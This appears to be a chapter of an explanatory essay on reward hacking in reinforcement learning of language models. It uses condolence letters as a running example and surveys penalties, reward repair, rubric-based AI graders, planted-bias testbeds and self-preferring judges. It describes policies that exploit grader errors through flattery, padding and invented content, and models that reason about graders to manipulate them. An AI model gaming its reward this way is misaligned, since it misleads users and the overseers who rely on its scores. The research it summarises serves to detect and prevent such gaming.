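Reward-seeking spreads while it increases reward, but the model also gets better at the task itself, and the spread stops once $q_L$ catches up with $q_R$. *Physics of RL* extends this to many training environments. If thinking about the grader helps in all of them, while each task's own skills help only in similar ones, then greater variety favours reward-seeking. Commenters on the essay fairly objected that arithmetic is also useful everywhere and isn't reward-seeking, and that reasoning about a grader has drawbacks the essay's analysis leaves out.

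Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes such arguments more precise. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers verified it on several training set-ups. The aim is to identify the pressures that favour misaligned traits so that developers can address them.

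The four premises don't depend on the agent seeking reward, since blind selection is enough to turn letters into flattery. Reward-seeking would make the argument stronger, because the agent could then exploit errors it hadn't stumbled on. By reasoning about what annotators find warm, it could work out that they reward invented memories before it had ever tried one. Gao and colleagues excluded this kind of deliberate manipulation from their curves because their models weren't capable of it, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models were.

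### Limiting the optimisation

The usual remedy is the KL penalty. In the flattery example, we can represent it by subtracting $c$ times the squared distance from the original letter, which has two units of each ingredient.

| Penalty weight $c$ | Substance | Flattery | Score | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.18 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.02 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 2.5 |
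| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 12.0 | 0 |

With the right weight, the penalty prevents the collapse, but readers still get less than half of the ten units of substance the agent could have given them. The penalty limits how far the agent follows the reward but doesn't correct the reward's errors. It also relies on a good starting model. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that developers of language models usually have one, but designers of other agents often don't.

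In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked no better than early stopping, which means ending training before quality falls. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Early stopping is simple, but the developer has to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold model. In the table, weights of 1 and 0.02 produce letters that are equally valuable to readers but score 5.6 and 11.5, so the developer can't tell from the score which side of the peak the agent is on. They need a separate measure, such as bereaved people's opinions of the letters, collected at intervals during training.

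Other limits guard better against rare, badly overrated outputs. A quantilizer, which Skalse and colleagues mention as an alternative to maximising reward, picks at random from a top-scoring share of the starting model's outputs. If that share is 10%, no letter can become more than ten times as likely as before, so the one-in-a-million letter can rise only to one in 100,000, however much the reward model overrates it. The drawback is that the same limit applies to excellent letters. Another option is to score each output by a cautious estimate that is lower where data are scarce. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Banghua Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained this way can succeed where one trained on the plain fitted reward fails, provided the data cover the right behaviour.

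### Repairing the reward

Developers can also correct the reward as training exposes its faults, most simply by collecting fresh labels on the agent's latest outputs and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing training into $k$ such rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, assuming for simplicity that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. Fresh labels reduce the errors caused by unfamiliar outputs, but not the ordinary noise that the $\alpha$ term reflects.

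Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from a reward written by hand and learn a correction, $g$, from people's preferences:

$$\hat{r}(s, a, s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

One of their examples is a traffic system that is rewarded for the average speed of cars and could increase its reward by blocking the ramps onto a motorway. Their method trains a policy on the current reward, then has people compare its behaviour with that of a safe reference policy and choose the better one. The method is designed to change the reward only where it disagrees with that choice. It favours lowering the reward for the worse behaviour over raising it for the better one, because most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high. It then trains a new policy and repeats the process.

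On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, using preferences to correct a faulty reward matched or beat every alternative tested, and needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. This efficiency makes sense because the comparisons concentrate on the behaviour that the faulty reward encourages. However, the preferences in these experiments came from a simulation that used the true reward.

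With condolence letters, the method would compare the all-flattery letter, which scores 12, with an evenly balanced one that scores 11. Widows would choose the balanced letter, and the correction would lower the reward for flattery. The original annotators, if they still judged by $s + 1.2f$, would usually choose the flattering letter and leave the error uncorrected. They might do better than that formula suggests, because ten units of flattery could seem absurd even to them, although two had seemed charming. If they don't notice, only judges who don't make the same mistake can correct the reward.

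## Rewards from written criteria and AI graders

Someone who judges a whole letter at once may let a single endearment decide the verdict, and the label won't show it. A developer can instead break the quality into written criteria and have a language model check each one. Developers call such a list a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a common version, in which a positive weight marks something a response should contain and a negative weight marks a fault. For each criterion $k$ with weight $w_k$, the AI grader answers yes ($g_k = 1$) or no ($g_k = 0$), and the reward is

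$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a developer sets four criteria for condolence letters. The agent writes a letter that recalls the dead man teaching a neighbour's son to fish but offers no help.

| Criterion | Weight | Grader's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls a specific memory of the dead man | 4 | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Offers practical help | 3 | No | 0 of 3 |
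| Says the writer is sorry | 1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Tells the widow how she ought to feel | −2 | No | 2 of 2 |

The letter earns 7 of 10 points, so its reward is 0.7. In training, the agent writes several letters for each request, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

### What a rubric gains and what it assumes

The table shows where a letter lost points, whereas a reward model gives only a score, such as 0.7. If widows turn out to dislike offers of help from strangers, the developer can delete that criterion without collecting new labels. Outsiders can also read the criteria and object to them. Because the criteria are more definite than the word "warm", it matters less that annotators interpret that word differently.

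AI graders can also be very consistent. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) collected three separate verdicts on each criterion, and only 1.27% of verdicts differed from the consensus. This is evidence that the verdicts are reliable, but not that they are correct. A grader that repeats the same mistake gives training a steadier error to exploit than one whose mistakes vary. The consistency may also depend on the prompt, since some of the AI judges that Wu tested accepted choices they had never made.

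Written guidance seems to help human annotators too. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people check preference labels and then trained reward models on the results. The annotators' work raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also saw notes on the type of task and what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 points when they followed a full protocol with search engines and AI tools.

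All this assumes that people can put the quality into words. This letter earns all 10 points but reads like a memo: "I am sorry for your loss. Peter once repaired my gate. I can drive you to appointments on Tuesdays." The developer could add the criterion "The letter is warm", but then the grader would have to make the judgement that the rubric was meant to replace. Vague criteria like this one cover what precise criteria miss, but they are harder to check. Rubrics therefore suit a medical answer, which should mention particular symptoms and risks, better than they suit a condolence letter.

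### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how reliable rubric rewards remain during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. In each subject they ran the same training twice and changed only the grader, using the cheap, weak GPT-4o-mini in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in the other. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. On answers written before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones. The strong grader agreed on 92% in both subjects.

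Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met. They then calculated the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected.

| Grader used in training | Subject | New credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
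| Strong | Science | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the newly awarded credit was for things that none of the three judges could find in the answers. The training reward kept rising while the judges' score levelled off. Credit that the judges rejected increased by almost the same amount for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a more capable policy did not avoid the problem.

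The 65% applies only to new credit, not to everything the grader had accepted. Some of the rise may also have occurred because grading mistakes account for more of the credit left to gain once a policy has made most of the genuine improvements available to it. But results on HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by physicians, suggest that the answers did get worse. With the weak grader, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the strong grader the improvement lasted to the end.

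Ordinary validation would have given little warning of the weak grader's false credits. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and scientific experts on a separate set of answers, using a score from 0 to 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. The weak grader scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, and the strong one scored 80 in both. The weak grader produced about seven times as many false credits during training, even though it scored only about five points lower. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81, hardly better than the strong grader, so the panel may sometimes be wrong when it rejects credit that the strong grader gave.

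The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here apply them to condolence letters.

| Mistake | Share of false credits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | "Offers help and names a day": the letter offers help but names no day |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | "Recalls a specific memory": the letter says that everyone has fond memories |
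| Checking too loosely | 29.4% | "Mentions his work as a nurse": the letter mentions his career |

The proportions hardly differed between the two graders or changed over training. Stronger models apparently make the same kinds of mistake, only less often.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using a panel. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how probable those answers would be if it had not seen the rubric. As training succeeds, the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric, so their probability rises. In all four runs, this measure closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The measure should help when the grader is weak, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric because its standard is answers written to fit that rubric.

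### Faults that the rubric leaves out

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer, because the rubric may omit something that matters. To separate omission from grader error, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong grader and compared its answers with those of the same model before rubric training. Panel judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts. The same judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. ("Untrained" refers only to the rubric stage, since the starting model had already learned to follow instructions.)

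Without the rubric, the judges rated answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Change after rubric training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The trained model's answers were on average 2.8 times as long as before, probably because the rubrics mostly rewarded including content. Criteria that check whether an answer contains something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Over training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, since they did not retrain with different weights.

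The judges without a rubric still had a prompt that listed the qualities to rate and instructed them to count false claims and to score an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, accurate one. Some of their preference for the untrained model may reflect that prompt, and no patients or doctors compared the answers. Still, the drop in factual correctness is hard to attribute to the judges' taste.

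A better grader can correct grading errors but can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric, because even a perfect grader scores only what the rubric covers. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the stronger grader reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But in all four runs, judges without the rubric still preferred the starting model.

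The HealthBench score had meanwhile improved under the strong grader. This is only limited evidence that the answers got better, because HealthBench is itself a rubric, with 76% of its weight on what an answer contains. Two rubrics with the same bias will both give an answer a high score even if it is bloated.

Adding penalties should fix known faults. A developer who finds that letters have grown to three pages, for example, can penalise length. But it is much easier to list what a good letter should contain than all the ways it might go wrong. Few developers would think to forbid comparing the widow's loss to the death of a pet until the agent had done it.

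### Inferring one quality from the verdicts

A weighted sum has another weakness. Two letters can earn the same total by meeting different criteria, even if those criteria say very different things about how good the letters are. Yazdani and colleagues address this with Rubric Response Theory, which uses item response theory to estimate a letter's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts. The chance that a letter of quality $z$ meets criterion $k$ is

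$$P_k(z) = \Phi\big(a_k (z - b_k)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, $b_k$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_k$ is its discrimination. A small network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains the verdicts, after allowing for the assumption that most responses are near average.

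For example, two criteria might have equal weight and average difficulty ($b = 0$). "Recalls a specific memory" has a discrimination of 2, so a letter one unit above average meets it 98% of the time and a letter one unit below meets it only 2% of the time. "Has fewer than 200 words" has a discrimination of 0.5, so the figures are 69% and 31%. A long letter that recalls a memory meets one criterion, and so does a short letter that doesn't recall one.

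| Letter | Weighted sum | Inferred quality |
|---|---|---|
| Long, with a memory | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Short, without a memory | 0.5 | −0.36 |

The inferred qualities are based on the assumption that quality has a standard deviation of 1. They differ because the memory is much better evidence of a good letter than brevity is.

With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, Rubric Response Theory raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 points over the ordinary weighted sum, across four sets of medical, scientific and general prompts. The gain did not appear with two other models, where the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had a single training run, and the score counts criteria that an AI judge considers met, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the answers. The method may be more useful for reducing the amount of grading, because it can pick the criterion whose verdict would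 be most informative about the responses at hand. A policy trained with only half of the criteria judged scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the weighted sum of them all.

The method assumes that all the criteria measure one shared quality. Yazdani and colleagues found that a single quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts, and that the rest came largely from similarly worded criteria. It is plausible that one quality would account for most of the dependence in medical and scientific answers, since a well-informed answer tends to meet many criteria.

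But a criterion can be important without being related to the others. Suppose a rubric for letters to colleagues includes "Does not reveal the cause of death". If good and bad letters break this rule equally often, its fitted discrimination will be low. Breaking it will then hardly change the reward, even if the developer considers it the most important rule. Rubric Response Theory replaces an ordinary rubric's weights, which record how much each criterion should count, with a measure of how much each verdict reveals about the letter's overall quality. The check on dependence would not expose the problem, because an unrelated criterion adds no dependence to explain.

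Conflicting criteria cause a different failure. If candid letters tend to fail the criteria for comfort, no single quality makes a letter more likely to meet the criteria for both candour and comfort. The model requires every discrimination to be positive, so either one set of criteria comes out as nearly uninformative or the model fits both badly. Yazdani and colleagues suggest modelling several qualities for rubrics with explicit trade-offs, but the developer would then have to decide how to combine the qualities into one reward.

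A grader bias that affects every criterion also looks like shared quality. In simulations where the grader made errors on only some criteria, Rubric Response Theory stayed closer to the correct rewards than a simple count of criteria met, but the simple count did slightly better when the grader was too lenient towards long responses in general.

### Dropping criteria at random

If a rubric never changes, an agent can use the same trick to earn points at every training step. For example, it can satisfy "well organised" by opening every answer with a tidy summary, whatever the content. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such tricks less reliable by leaving out a random share of the criteria at each step. The grader uses the same remaining criteria for all responses to a prompt, so the comparison between them stays fair.

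They first measured the problem, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, as a stronger judge. They tested the policy on questions from other benchmarks. In medicine, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell almost 22 points from its peak. Over-optimisation evidently affects readable criteria much as it affects fitted reward models.

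The table gives the stronger judge's average score late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Subject | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |

Peak scores were about the same with and without dropout, so dropout helped by slowing the decline that followed. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half of the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

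Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, which weaken the effect of dropping criteria at random. If two criteria both reward a tidy summary and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group together.

They suggest, as an intuition rather than an established explanation, that randomly omitting criteria slows strategies that rely on a single criterion more than it slows broad improvement. Averaged over many steps, dropout still rewards the same criteria in roughly the same proportions. It can delay exploitation of a rubric, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

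### Planting a bias in the grader

Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed with a known, planted bias. One judge scores the response against the rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature, such as self-praise. CHERRL records the rubric score and the bonus separately, so researchers can see when the policy starts to pursue the bonus.

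Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each of four planted biases on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Six of the eight combinations led to reward hacking. To explain why it began so much earlier in some runs, they calculated an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if successful responses had the feature more often than unsuccessful ones.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
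|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded tended to accompany good answers. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because training on quality also makes that feature more common, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus. For condolence letters, this suggests that an agent would discover a grader's bias toward endearments well before a bias toward letters that include the word "heartfelt" to describe themselves. Unfortunately, the biases it finds first are also the hardest to notice, because the features they reward look like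 part of good writing.

Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general test that also uses an AI judge, some of the affected models' scores barely fell. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge shares some of the preferences the models had learned to satisfy.

They also tested whether an AI agent could find where the hacking started from the training records alone, without knowing the planted bias. The best version detected all six cases, and its estimates were off from the reference steps by a total of 120 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three cases. A flattering letter may look fine on its own, and the drift becomes obvious only when someone compares it with letters from earlier in training.

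Reward hacking is easier to study in CHERRL than in practice. CHERRL's bonus is large and depends on a feature that a judge can recognise, while real biases may be slight and mixed together. Its "clean" score also comes from a language model, so any preference that model already had counts as quality.

### Whether AI graders share human tastes

Liu and colleagues compared several ways of labelling preferences against human-verified labels. They separated objective pairs, such as those that depend on a fact or a piece of code, from subjective ones.

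| Labelling method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| AI guided by people, with similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The AI judges' agreement was 6 percentage points lower than people's on objective pairs and 13 points lower on subjective ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the AI judges achieved about four fifths of people's above-chance agreement on objective pairs but only half on subjective ones. The best results came from showing the AI similar pairs that people had already labelled, which suggests that AI judges have to get much of the taste from human examples.

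The annotators used search engines and AI tools to produce the verified labels, which favors methods that work similarly. They also discarded pairs when they couldn't decide on a preference, so the hardest subjective cases are missing. Most of the AI judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may do better.

Written criteria narrow the gap only partly. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025) had AI judges rate reports on data by averaging scores for criteria such as correctness and depth, then compared the judges' rankings with those of four experts. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no association. Average $\tau$ ranged from 0.40 to 0.65, so judge and expert agreed on roughly 70% to 83% of pairs of reports. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, so even an ideal judge could not have matched them all.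 But each ranking covered just five reports, spread from the judge's lowest score to its highest, and reports of similar quality would have been harder to rank.

AI graders can disagree with people because of systematic bias as well as random error. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models such as GPT-4 could distinguish their own text from other text with some accuracy, and tended to score their own higher. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. None reached the standard it expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. So the bias persists in some of the most capable models available. A grader with this bias would reward an agent for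 writing as the grader does. A plain letter from a grieving friend could score lower than a polished one with less content, and training would push the agent further towards polish.

Using judges from different companies, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for their panel, can reduce the effect of one model's preference for its own style. It doesn't remove preferences the models share, and models trained on similar text and human feedback may share many. Narrow criteria are probably a better defence, because checking whether a letter offers practical help leaves less room for a grader's preferences than deciding which of two letters is better.

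However, narrow criteria disadvantage people with unusual preferences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their written guidelines, which made annotators more consistent, may fail to capture minority preferences. A widow who wants only a line saying that someone is thinking of her, without memories or offers of help, would score the fishing letter lower than it scores on the rubric. Even a grader that applied the rubric perfectly would give the letter she wants 2 points out of 10.
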